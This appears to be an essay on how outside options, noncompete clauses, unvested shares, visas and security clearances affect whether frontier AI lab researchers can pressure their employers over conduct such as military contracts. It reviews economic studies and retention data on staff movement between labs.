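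Caldwell and Danieli tested whether outside options affect pay by comparing people who worked in the same industry in different parts of Germany, where they had different industries to move to. They used national trends in those other industries as the instrument, to exclude anything peculiar to the local economy. Having 10 percent more options raised wages by about 1.7 percent. In the published version, Caldwell and Danieli (2024), differences in options explain 20 percent of the gap in earnings between men and women, mostly because commuting and moving are harder for women. Their index of outside options also helped predict which workers recovered fastest from a mass layoff, which is a useful check because a layoff forces people to take one of their alternatives.

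If highly educated workers had not been more willing to take distant jobs, they would have had fewer options than other workers, probably because their skills tend to be tied to one industry. An AI researcher who can't move to another city may have fewer alternatives than a large salary suggests. The index also gives no weight to jobs that similar people never take. For example, a surgeon could work as a plumber, but surgeons don't, so the index doesn't count plumbing among a surgeon's options.

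The index can seriously overstate an objector's options. It records where people work, so five kinds of job at labs with the same military contract would raise a researcher's score even if the researcher would refuse them all on principle.

Workers also need to hear about their options. Sydnee Caldwell and Nikolaj Harmon used Danish records to follow workers whose former coworkers had moved to other companies. When those companies were expanding, the workers were more likely to change jobs, and those who stayed tended to get raises. News of openings seems to travel through former coworkers and to help people bargain even if they never leave. Frontier labs hire repeatedly from the same small pool, so their researchers probably have many such contacts, who could also tell them when a rival has dropped a safeguard.

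Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026) ran experiments that randomly varied Uber drivers' pay, and compared drivers who could also work for a competitor with those who couldn't. When drivers had access to a single rival platform, their work for Uber responded nearly twice as strongly to its pay. They estimate that this access also shrank the gap between drivers' pay and the value of their work to Uber from 68 percent to about 50 percent. This suggests that one lab holding out against common contract terms could matter a good deal to objectors elsewhere. However, drivers can switch platforms within minutes, while a researcher gives up a good deal to change employers and can't easily go back.

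Whether a better alternative leads to a raise or a resignation seems to depend on how well paid the worker is. *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?* (Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, 2021) studied people in Washington State who held two jobs, for whom higher pay in the second job meant a better alternative to the main one. When pay in the second job rose, workers in the top quarter of the wage distribution also earned more in their main job. Workers lower in the distribution got no raise in their main job but were more likely to leave it, which suggests that their employers made take-it-or-leave-it wage offers.

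Frontier researchers are paid far more than most people in that top quarter, so labs will presumably negotiate with them over pay. But a lab can raise one researcher's pay without changing anyone else's, whereas a military contract applies to the whole company. Even a very well-paid researcher may therefore be unable to bargain over the lab's conduct and able only to leave, like the low-wage workers in Washington.

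*Outside options and the sharing of match-specific rents* (2025) found that people who had just changed jobs earned more if their skills had suited the previous job well, apparently because they had used that job as a bargaining tool when negotiating the new one. This mattered more than how well their skills suited the new job. The study covered only wages, but a researcher may likewise have the most influence before joining a lab, when staying put is still possible. That would be a good time to ask for a written promise about what the work will be used for.

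### Quitting without another job

If every rival has adopted the same terms, an objector can still quit and look for something else, but the best-known evidence on that threat is discouraging. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer, Samuel Young and Josef Zweimüller studied reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria that made being out of work less costly for some groups of workers than for others. In the standard bargaining model, those workers should have been able to insist on higher pay, but their wages barely changed. Schubert and colleagues cite this result in a model that leaves out unemployment, and Caldwell and Danieli contrast it with the evidence that alternatives at other firms do affect wages.

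Employers may not believe that anyone would give up a job to live on benefits. If so, the finding is bad news for staff at labs that offer the same terms, because managers respond to the prospect of losing someone to a rival but may ignore a threat to quit without another job to go to.

Unlike a typical Austrian worker, an AI researcher who has earned a frontier lab's salary for several years may not need another job soon, and managers know this. People who quit on principle also aren't asking for more money, so the failure of such threats to raise wages is only indirect evidence about them. The Austrian result also covers only what employers concede before anyone quits, not how much a departure hurts the employer.

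### Mistaken beliefs about rivals

A threat to leave also depends on what jobs workers think are available, and they can be badly wrong. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024) asked German workers how their pay would change if they had to move to their next-best employer, and compared the answers with objective benchmarks. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10 percent expected a change of only 1 percent. They assumed other employers paid roughly what they already earned, and those at low-paying firms underestimated wages elsewhere. An employer can therefore pay badly without losing many people, even when better-paying jobs are available.

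Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2024), in *Firm Pay and Worker Search*, found that workers were better informed. They asked full-time German employees about specific other firms and linked the answers to social security records. Workers expected some firms to pay much more than others, their expectations closely matched the firms' actual pay policies, and they directed their job searches accordingly. The two studies used different questions, which may partly explain why their results differ, since a person might know which local company pays best and still be wrong about what it would offer them.

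AI researchers probably know more than most workers about pay elsewhere, since they hear about it from recruiters and the press. A lab's conduct is harder to see from outside, because the lab may publish its safety rules but not its military contract or how often it has rushed a test. Researchers who assume, as the German workers did about pay, that other labs are much like their own would see no point in leaving even if a rival were considerably better. Their employer would then be as safe from resignations as if the labs had really converged. Researchers who wrongly believed a rival was better would be more willing to quit, which would help objectors until they joined the rival and discovered the mistake.

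### What people give up for work they approve of

Economists have also studied how much pay people will give up for a job they like better, or how much extra they demand for one they dislike. The bargaining model used invented figures for the pay people give up.

Economists have long argued that employers must pay extra for dangerous or unpleasant work, because workers could otherwise do something else. Bender and Mridha, in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, point out that this argument assumes a worker can always find a job without the danger or unpleasantness. They show in theory that the extra pay should be lower where workers risk being unemployed. American survey data supported this for jobs with a risk of injury, where estimates of the extra pay were too low when researchers ignored local unemployment.

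Bender and Mridha studied a shortage of jobs, but their reasoning also applies when employers offer the same terms. If every lab accepts the same military contract, no lab has to pay its staff extra for accepting it, however much they dislike it. The lack of extra pay therefore wouldn't show whether researchers didn't care about the contract or had nowhere else to go.

These sacrifices are hard to measure because the most able people tend to get jobs that are both better paid and more pleasant. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) dealt with this by comparing job offers made to the same young biologist. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered less money than employers that did not. Many AI researchers value the same freedom, but it benefits the researcher, who might accept less pay for it without caring what the employer does to anyone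 else.

In experiments on immoral work, Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found that people wanted more money for work they considered immoral, and that those least bothered by it were the most willing to take it. The extra pay an employer needs to offer therefore depends on how many people it can find who don't mind the work, and the strongest objectors may have no effect on it. A lab that needs fifty engineers for a military project can ignore a hundred who refuse if it can find fifty equally good ones who don't mind. It would have more difficulty if the project required a rare skill and most people with that skill objected.

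In field experiments, Vanessa Burbano found that people hired online for short jobs asked for less pay after reading about the employer's social responsibility. This gives companies a financial reason to behave well, or at least to advertise that they do. The workers had only the employer's message to rely on, and an AI lab can attract people in the same way by describing itself as the responsible one, until its staff learn otherwise.

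These studies support the assumption that many people will accept somewhat lower pay to work for an employer whose conduct they prefer. That preference gives them no leverage when all employers behave alike, so measuring it exactly would mainly help estimate how many people might leave the field.

### From pay to conduct

There is some evidence that outside options affect workers' safety as well as their pay. Russell Sage Foundation's *R. Jisung Park* describes a project by Park and Anna Stansbury that uses about 15 million workers' compensation claims from California. Workers with better options in other occupations suffered fewer injuries. Stansbury, Park and Paul Stainier wrote an October 2025 working paper titled *Better Outside Options Reduce Workplace Injuries*.

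An injury rate is still an indirect measure of conduct. It might fall because employers bought safer equipment for fear of losing staff, or because workers with good alternatives refused dangerous tasks. In either case, the workers who could leave were also the people in danger. An employer that installs a guard rail benefits its staff, much as it would by raising their pay. But when an AI lab turns down a military contract or delays a model for more testing, most of the benefit goes to people who don't work there. An employee who is satisfied with a raise may stop pressing for such decisions.

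None of these studies measured whether an employer gave up a customer, a product or a practice because staff objected to it and could leave. Conduct may not respond to outside options the way pay does. An employer can raise one person's pay privately, in small steps, until that person agrees to stay, but many decisions about conduct are public, apply to everyone and can't be divided. A lab can hardly give up 3 percent of a military contract because its researchers have slightly better options. It may ignore a gradual improvement in those options for years, then suddenly reverse its decision when enough people are ready to leave. Some changes in conduct, though, cost less than a raise. A lab might run one more safety test if that would keep a researcher who could otherwise demand much higher pay.

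A direct test would need a change in one lab's conduct that had nothing to do with events at its rivals. If a new owner made one lab adopt a strict limit on military use, an economist could see whether objectors at other labs became more likely to leave, and whether managers at the labs with the most to lose changed their own terms. The economist could also compare specialists, who depend heavily on other labs for work, with engineers who could go almost anywhere. This would help separate the effect of the new option from everything else happening in the industry. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, so even a large effect would be hard to tell from chance.

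Frontier researchers also differ greatly from the workers in these studies. Schubert and colleagues used the average hourly wage for each occupation in a metropolitan area, which would combine a few hundred researchers at frontier labs with a much larger group of computer scientists. Much of a lab researcher's pay also comes in shares, and the data stop in 2019, before the current competition for AI talent. The German and Austrian results describe broad national workforces, in which hardly anyone could delay an employer's main product by leaving. A star researcher might be able to, and could therefore get concessions that the averages in these studies would not show.

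## Noncompetes, unvested shares, visas and security clearances

A researcher who has found a better employer may have a contract that forbids the move for a year, or may lose valuable unvested shares by resigning. In the bargaining model, these obstacles raise *k*, the cost of leaving. Convergence among employers instead removes the difference in conduct that made leaving worthwhile.

Suppose the cook's contract bars work at any other restaurant in town for a year. The restaurant across the street still throws its old fish away, so the cook can wait out the year and move there. If that restaurant starts selling old fish too, waiting won't help.

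### What happened when noncompete laws changed

A noncompete is a contract clause that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time, typically one or two years for engineers. Employers like noncompetes because it is easier to find out where someone works than whether they are passing on secrets. To study the effects of these clauses, economists have looked for places where the law changed. They can't learn much from simply comparing California, which bans noncompetes, with states that allow them, because California differs in too many other ways.

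Michigan banned noncompetes in 1905 and legalized them in March 1985, apparently by accident, when its legislature repealed the ban as part of a general antitrust reform. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008) found no mention of noncompetes in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis. Lawyers soon noticed the change and told their clients. The researchers followed 98,468 inventors who had filed patents before the repeal in Michigan or in one of ten states that continued not to enforce noncompetes. They counted a job change whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company.

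Michigan's inventors became less mobile relative to those in the other states. Marx and Fleming later put the difference at 8.1 percent in *Non-compete Agreements*. The 2008 draft had put it at 19.8 percent for inventors outside the auto industry, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Inventors who specialized in a narrow technology lost the most mobility, probably because most of the companies that could use their skills competed with their employer. Most of the companies that could use a specialized safety researcher's skills also compete with the researcher's employer.

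Hawaii made the opposite change on July 1, 2015, when it banned noncompetes in new contracts at technology businesses. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared Hawaii's technology workers with other workers in Hawaii and with technology workers in other states, then combined the two comparisons to exclude anything that affected all of Hawaii or the whole technology industry. The rate at which technology workers left their employers rose 11 to 12.5 percent, and new hires' pay rose about 4 percent. Average pay for all technology workers rose only 0.7 percent, as one would expect if most of them still had their old contracts. The departures include layoffs as well as resignations, and the result may not hold elsewhere because Hawaii is a small state with few technology companies.

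*The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2023) examines 73 changes in state noncompete law between 1991 and 2014. Courts made about nine-tenths of them, and judges have less freedom than legislators to respond to the state of the economy, so economic conditions are less likely to explain the results. Raising the strictness of enforcement from the 25th to the 75th percentile of states lowered average earnings by about 2 percent. Workers changed jobs about as often overall. But in industries that use noncompetes heavily, moves to another employer in the same industry fell by 3.8 percent, with no detectable change in moves to other industries. Noncompetes therefore mainly block moves to rivals, which are the moves that matter most to a researcher who wants to stay in AI.

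Johnson and colleagues also found signs that noncompetes weaken workers' bargaining position. Stricter enforcement cut pay most in occupations that people seldom leave. It also seemed to cut pay just across the state border, where the law had not changed, by about three-quarters as much as within the state. The researchers suggest that employers create fewer openings when noncompetes make them hard to fill, which affects even people who never signed one. Workers' pay in lenient states reflected the best job market since they were hired, while in strict states it reflected the market when they were hired, so workers there apparently couldn't use a later boom to bargain for more. A researcher who signed a strict noncompete before the current competition for AI talent might have the same problem.

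The effects look much larger for inventors. Reinmuth and Rockall found that five years after a typical strengthening of noncompetes, the share of inventors changing employers had fallen by 31 percent overall and by 64 percent at firms that had received venture capital. Those firms resemble frontier labs more closely than the average American employer does.

Some workers obey noncompetes even when nobody sues. Matt Marx interviewed 52 people who held patents in speech recognition. A quarter of those who had signed a noncompete and then changed jobs had left the industry, though their old employers had not sued them. Many of those who left reported lower pay and decaying skills. Some engineers hid their new workplace from former colleagues and lost touch with them. Such secrecy would also make it harder for researchers to learn how a rival lab behaves.

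Workers often learn about a noncompete too late to bargain over it. In a survey of engineers, nearly 70 percent of those with a noncompete said the employer had asked them to sign it only after they accepted the job. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill and Freiberg randomly varied the noncompetes in about 14,000 offers of short freelance jobs at two finance firms. Removing the noncompete increased moves between competing employers by 30 to 57 percent, but many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended.

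### Noncompete law in the United States and Britain

Noncompetes do not explain why researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco stay. Section 16600 of California's business code voids any contract that restrains someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business", with a few exceptions, such as the sale of a company. Since January 2024, California has also treated these clauses as void regardless of where or when the worker signed them. Employers there can still sue over trade secrets, but a researcher who leaves without taking any faces much less legal risk. In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, whom it accused of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI.

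The United States has no general federal ban on noncompetes. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule in April 2024 that would have banned almost all of them, but a federal court in Texas set it aside on August 20, 2024, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The law therefore still varies by state. Most states enforce noncompetes that they consider reasonable in length and scope, but Hawaii still bans them for technology businesses, as Ezel's *Employee Non-Compete Agreement and Enforceability Memo* notes.

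British courts also enforce reasonable noncompetes. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, one of the largest frontier labs, had noncompetes of six months for some of its London staff and up to a year for some senior researchers. Some of them spent that time on full pay with no work to do. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher then at Microsoft, said publicly that DeepMind employees contacted him every week, desperate to escape their notice periods and noncompetes. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively.

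A researcher who spends a year on leave at full pay loses little money, and one who objects to a project may welcome it. But a researcher falls behind after a year away from frontier models, and a rival may not want to wait that long to hire them. People worried about a race between labs might see an advantage, since a researcher on paid leave isn't speeding up any lab's models.

Britain may soon loosen these restrictions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on October 9, 2026, that the government would legislate on noncompetes. The stated aim is to stop them from holding back innovation, according to *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026). AI companies had pressed for this. *Britain plans to scrap the noncompete rules that angered AI startups* (Syzov, 2026), a report in Ukrainian, describes an open letter from Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former DeepMind employees. Twenty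 founders signed the letter, which called for an end to noncompetes and long notice periods.

Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* summarizes a UK government working paper of November 2025, whose options ranged from a complete ban on noncompetes to a limit on their length. One option would ban them below a certain salary and cap them at three months above it. The competition regulator, the CMA, endorsed that general approach in February 2026. DeepMind's highly paid AI researchers would presumably be above the threshold, so they would still have noncompetes, but shorter ones. Finance and consulting lobbies have urged Burnham to reform the clauses instead of scrapping them (Ingham 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The government's autumn Budget gave employers little further detail, according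 to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

Even a complete ban on noncompetes might not let people move quickly. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to make more use of gardening leave, in which an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll through a long notice period but does no work. The employer can forbid them to work for anyone else during this period because they are still an employee. The government has said it will look at notice periods too.

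### Shares that leavers lose or cannot sell

In California, unvested shares are probably a bigger barrier to quitting than noncompetes. Researchers earn their shares gradually over several years, a process called *vesting*. Under a common arrangement in technology companies, a quarter of the grant vests at the end of the first year and the rest vests in installments over the next three. Someone with a $4 million grant who quits after eleven months gets none of it, and someone who quits after two years gives up $2 million, or $6 million if the company's value has tripled since the grant. So as a lab succeeds, staff who object to its methods give up more money by quitting.

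Unvested equity seems to keep people in their jobs. In 2005 many American companies let executives' stock options vest early to avoid a new accounting expense, so some chief executives had much less to lose by leaving. Torsten Jochem, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner found that these chief executives became roughly three times as likely to leave voluntarily. Chief executives differ from researchers in many ways, but few other studies have isolated the effect of vesting so well.

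Some labs have shortened the time before a new employee's first shares vest. OpenAI cut it from a year to six months in 2025 and abolished it later that year. It probably did so to compete for recruits, but the change also helps anyone who discovers a serious objection in their first few months.

Vested shares can also keep people from quitting, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. Many labs hold *tender offers*, in which investors buy shares from staff at a fixed price. In October 2025 OpenAI's current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The company decides when to hold a tender offer and who may take part, so a former employee still depends on its goodwill. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had at one point let current employees sell up to $10 million each but limited former employees to $2 million.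 OpenAI then said it would treat both groups alike.

A stock market listing, for which Anthropic has already issued a prospectus, would reduce that dependence. After a listing, employees usually have to wait some months, but can then sell vested shares to anyone. Before they can sell, they have a strong reason to stay and keep quiet, because a scandal could lower the price. Once they have sold, some will be rich enough to leave the field without worrying about pay. A listing therefore probably weakens the threat to quit for a time and then strengthens it, although unvested shares continue to hold people back.

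Coxon quit despite having unvested shares, but labs don't need to deter everyone from leaving. Under the bargaining model, the prospect of losing shares keeps all employees except those with the strongest objections, who are also the most likely to accept a loss for their principles.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also threaten to take back shares that its employees had already earned. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing all their vested equity.

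The threat depended on two documents. The equity terms required departing employees to sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days or forfeit their vested units. The release that OpenAI then gave them contained the ban on criticism. An employee could therefore earn equity over several years and learn only on leaving that keeping it required agreeing not to criticize the company. Other documents let the company exclude former employees from tender offers, which could make the equity almost worthless to them for years even if they kept it.

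Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Few people can afford to lose that much, and the secrecy clause made it hard for anyone else to know whether a former employee's silence was due to an agreement.

After Piper's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision allowing it and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing the provision, some of which bore his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them.

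Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used such clauses. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included bans on criticism. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to reveal it and to raise concerns about safety.

These agreements mainly suppressed public warnings, which can restrain a lab even when its rivals behave the same way. They did not make it more expensive to leave quietly, since an employee who signed could join a rival the next day and keep their vested equity. OpenAI still lost that person's work. If Coxon had been bound by such an agreement and had a large vested stake, his warning might have cost him far more.

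OpenAI withdrew the terms because they became public, after at least one person had refused to sign. This is one of the few cases where a lab clearly changed its conduct soon after a departure. But the change concerned how OpenAI treated its own staff, and the company gave up very little by making it.

### Visas

Many AI researchers can stay in the country where they work only if they have an employer there. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that in 2022 only 37 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States. Many of the others have become citizens or permanent residents, so the share on temporary visas is smaller than 63 percent.

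The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, covers a specific job with one employer. When that job ends, even by resignation, the holder usually has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, switch to another immigration status or leave the country. The visa is a modest obstacle for someone who already has an offer from a rival lab, because a law passed in 2000 generally lets H-1B holders start a new job once the new employer has filed its petition, without waiting for approval. Frontier labs can easily afford the lawyers to handle the filing.

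Quitting without another job is much riskier. A citizen can spend six months looking for work, writing about what went wrong or raising money for a new company. An H-1B holder who tries this may have to move abroad, perhaps with a spouse whose right to live in the country depends on the same visa.

Applying for permanent residence also makes it harder to quit. The employer usually sponsors the application, and people born in India or China may wait many years because of per-country limits. Applicants who change jobs often keep their place in line once they have passed a certain stage, but the new employer may have to repeat some paperwork. Highly accomplished researchers can sometimes apply without an employer, which gives them another advantage over ordinary engineers.

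Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie found in American survey data that people on temporary work visas voluntarily changed jobs about as often as similar Americans. Their rate of job changes rose sharply when they received permanent residence, though, which suggests that some had been waiting to move. More direct evidence comes from the United Arab Emirates, which in 2011 began letting migrant workers change employers at the end of a contract without the old employer's permission. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang found that after the change, more workers moved to other employers and the pay of migrants already in the country rose. Most of those workers were far poorer than AI researchers and had faced much tighter restrictions.

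In Britain, a researcher on a Skilled Worker visa needs a new sponsor and new permission before changing employers, and usually has about 60 days to arrange this after a job ends. The Global Talent visa, which many scientists can get, does not depend on any employer. Two colleagues may therefore face quite different risks if they resign over the same decision.

### How each barrier combines with convergence

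The earlier invented example can show how barriers and convergence interact. The researcher could join a better rival at the same pay or take a $200,000 job outside AI, and either move cost $60,000.

Suppose a noncompete adds $200,000 to the cost of joining a rival, a visa adds $200,000 to the cost of leaving the field, and forfeited shares add $200,000 to the cost of either. The table shows how much yearly pay a researcher must be willing to give up per point of conduct before quitting is worthwhile.

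| Barrier | A better rival is hiring | All rivals behave alike |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Noncompete | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Visa | $15,000 | $93,000 |
| Forfeited shares | $65,000 | $93,000 |

While a noncompete is in force, a researcher can't join a rival, even one that behaves better. Anyone who objects strongly enough leaves AI instead, as some speech-recognition engineers did. If all rivals behave alike, abolishing the noncompete doesn't help a researcher who wants to leave on principle, though it would still help one who wants a raise. A British ban on noncompetes would therefore give objectors at DeepMind more leverage over a particular decision only if some other lab had made a better one.

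A visa, by contrast, hardly matters while a rival with better terms is hiring, but becomes a serious obstacle when the only alternative is to leave the field. Convergence on the same terms therefore hurts researchers on visas more than colleagues who object just as strongly.

Rivals can also pay to overcome many barriers. Nortel once paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive from a noncompete, and labs often compensate recruits for the shares they leave behind. A small nonprofit or a university usually can't afford to, so barriers tend to direct people toward the richest labs. In Michigan, inventors who changed jobs became more likely to join large firms after noncompetes became enforceable. When rivals offer the same terms, money can't solve the problem in this way. A rival has to change its conduct to attract objectors, and one that has just signed the same contract is unlikely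 to do so for a few recruits.

### Security clearances

Classified government work adds another barrier. A security clearance is an official decision that someone may see secret information. Americans can't apply for one on their own. A government agency, or a company approved for classified work, must sponsor them for a job that requires it. Investigators then look into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which can take many months for the highest levels. With rare exceptions, only citizens qualify, which rules out many of a lab's researchers.

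People with security clearances lose access to classified information when they leave the job. For about two years afterward, a new sponsor can usually restore access without a full investigation, if the last one is recent enough. After a longer gap, the person generally has to go through the process again. Agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearance decisions, although some require extra checks, such as a polygraph test.

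A security clearance makes it easier to move between employers that do classified work, because each can save months by hiring someone who already has one. It is no use at an employer that refuses such work, and will probably lapse if its holder moves there. An engineer who dislikes one defense contractor can choose from many others, but one who leaves because they object to military AI in general loses any extra pay the clearance brought.

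Recruiters' surveys often show that people with clearances are well paid, but these people also tend to have scarce skills and live in expensive places like Washington. No study comparable to the noncompete experiments appears to have measured how much a clearance itself raises pay or reduces moves out of defense work, so the size of this barrier for AI researchers is largely a guess.

Staff with clearances may also hesitate to complain, because the government can end a career by withdrawing a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Officials can't lawfully deny or withdraw a clearance to punish dissent, but a critic may have trouble proving that they did.

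### Lifelong secrecy

People who receive a clearance sign an agreement never to disclose classified information without permission. The agreement still binds them after they leave the job, and breaking it can lead to prosecution. Those with access to especially sensitive intelligence also agree to *prepublication review*, which requires them to send the government any writing that might draw on that intelligence, including opinion articles and novels, before publishing it.

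The penalty for skipping the review can be severe even if the writing contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency officer, published a book about the American withdrawal from Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still made him hand over all his earnings from the book. A federal appeals court upheld the review system again in 2021.

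A researcher who resigns over a classified use of AI can usually say that there was a disagreement, but not what it was about. Coxon's warning spread partly because he explained plainly what he thought his employers were doing wrong. A warning without the central fact is easy to dismiss, and an employer that knows this has less reason to fear a public resignation. Whistleblower laws still protect some reports of wrongdoing to inspectors and legislators, but customers and former colleagues would learn nothing from such a report.

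### Uses that staff never hear about

Secrecy can also keep people from considering whether to leave, since they can't resign over a use of their work that they don't know about. Google's employees could protest against Project Maven because word of it had spread inside the company.

Classified projects follow a rule called *need to know*, which gives even people with clearances only the information their own task requires. A lab might train a model in its ordinary offices and then supply it to a military customer that runs it on a closed network. The researchers who trained it may know that the customer exists but not what it does with the model. The lab's usual systems for detecting misuse may not work on that network. A few employees with clearances might see more, but they can't tell their colleagues.

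In the earlier example, a lab with a better rival nearby expected 25 of its 100 engineers to leave over a $20 million contract, which would cost the lab $25 million. If only ten engineers learn of the use they would object to, and a quarter of those ten leave, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million. The lab can then keep the contract, even though its staff's principles and alternatives haven't changed.

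Even that figure may be too high, because the ten who know are not a random sample. People who strongly oppose military work are unlikely to volunteer for a classified project or go through the investigation it requires, so those who learn the most about how the government uses a model will tend to object to it less than their colleagues would.

Leaks make the lab's position less secure. Suppose the ten keep quiet but there is a 10 percent chance that everyone finds out at once. The expected cost is again $2.5 million, but it now comes from a small chance of losing 25 engineers together. A cautious manager might turn down the contract to avoid that, while another might tighten security. More staff might also leave if they feel managers have deceived them than if they had known from the start.

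The terms of a classified contract are not always secret, even when the work is. Staff can then object to what the contract permits without knowing what the customer does, as some did over the Pentagon's terms in 2026. Objecting to the terms works best when the contract lists specific limits. Under "any lawful use" terms, a researcher has to decide whether to stay by considering everything the law might allow, and may never find out which of those uses occurred.

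## Who leaves AI labs, where they go and how replaceable they are

Despite these barriers, researchers change labs often. Most seem to move for money, more interesting work or a better chance of being at the winning lab, rather than because they object to their employer's conduct. Nobody appears to have published a separate count of those who leave because they object. The figures for all moves come mostly from investors and data companies, which have their own reasons for publishing them.

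### Retention and moves between labs

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and whose talent reports also advertise its database of job histories. It found that 80 percent of the employees Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier stayed through their second year. They joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the figure leaves out almost everyone who arrived after ChatGPT made the labs famous. SignalFire took its dates from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update. It excluded xAI as too new and counted all of Meta because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI division separately.

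Zeki Data, a British data company, instead counted how many people each lab hired for every one who left. Nolan (2026) reported the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information, compiled in August 2026, on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. It left out managers and nontechnical staff.

| Lab | Stayed two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki Data) |
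|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

If people leave at a steady rate, two-year retention of 80 percent at Anthropic and 67 percent at OpenAI means that about 11 and 18 percent of staff leave each year, respectively. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9 percent. The lab figures cover all jobs and only recent hires, who tend to leave sooner, so Anthropic's staff may be no more likely to leave than engineers at Apple or Microsoft.

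The number of hires per departure depends heavily on how fast a lab is growing. A lab of 100 people that loses 10 and doubles in size must hire 110, or 11 for each departure. If it loses the same 10 but grows only to 110, it must hire 20, or 2 for each departure. DeepMind went from about 12 hires per departure in 2023 to about 2 in 2026, and slower growth could account for much of that drop.

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If these ratios compare numbers of people, they partly reflect the labs' sizes. Suppose one lab has 2,000 engineers and another has 500. If 2 percent of the larger lab's engineers move to the smaller one (40 people) and 1 percent move the other way (5 people), the ratio is 8 to 1, but an engineer at the larger lab is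 only twice as likely to switch.

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving for cash offers, for shares in companies about to go public, and out of frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Zeki's researchers thought tighter publishing rules had also made DeepMind less attractive. Nobody in Nolan's account mentioned military work or weak safeguards. Most of this movement looks like ordinary turnover rather than exit in Hirschman's sense.

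Ordinary turnover can still weaken a protest. A lab that loses 18 percent of its staff every year already has recruiters looking for replacements, and ten more resignations over a contract might hardly stand out. SignalFire found that human resources and recruiting made up 9.2 percent of the staff at six frontier labs, a larger share than at the big technology companies.

### Where safety staff go

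The best-known figure for safety departures is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He said those who left had not coordinated and described them as "individually giving up". He suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for what it was building, but could not speak for all of them.

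Goldman named ten people who had left that year. At least five of them joined Anthropic, including Jan Leike, whose new job Fortune (2024) described as almost identical to his old one. Ilya Sutskever founded a company. A commenter on the forum post *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI* had earlier listed seven people who had left, two of whom OpenAI had fired over alleged leaks. Of the others, Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, and Cullen O'Keefe went to a nonprofit institute for AI law. Some safety researchers have also gone into government, such as Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind for what is now Britain's AI Security Institute.

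These lists are too short and include too many well-known people to give reliable percentages. They suggest that safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 went to a rival lab more often than anywhere else. The bargaining model predicts this, because many of them regarded Anthropic as the more careful company. If such people came to see all the labs as equally careless, they would have to choose between staying and the options few of them took in 2024.

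Founders do not always stay independent. Fortune (2026) reported that three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, the startup Mira Murati set up after leaving OpenAI, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the startup lost four co-founders within a year. The latest was Lilian Weng, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, who reportedly rejoined OpenAI two days after resigning from the startup, to lead work on AI systems that improve themselves.

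Universities seem to lose more people to the labs than they gain from them. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as professors and students leave for the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

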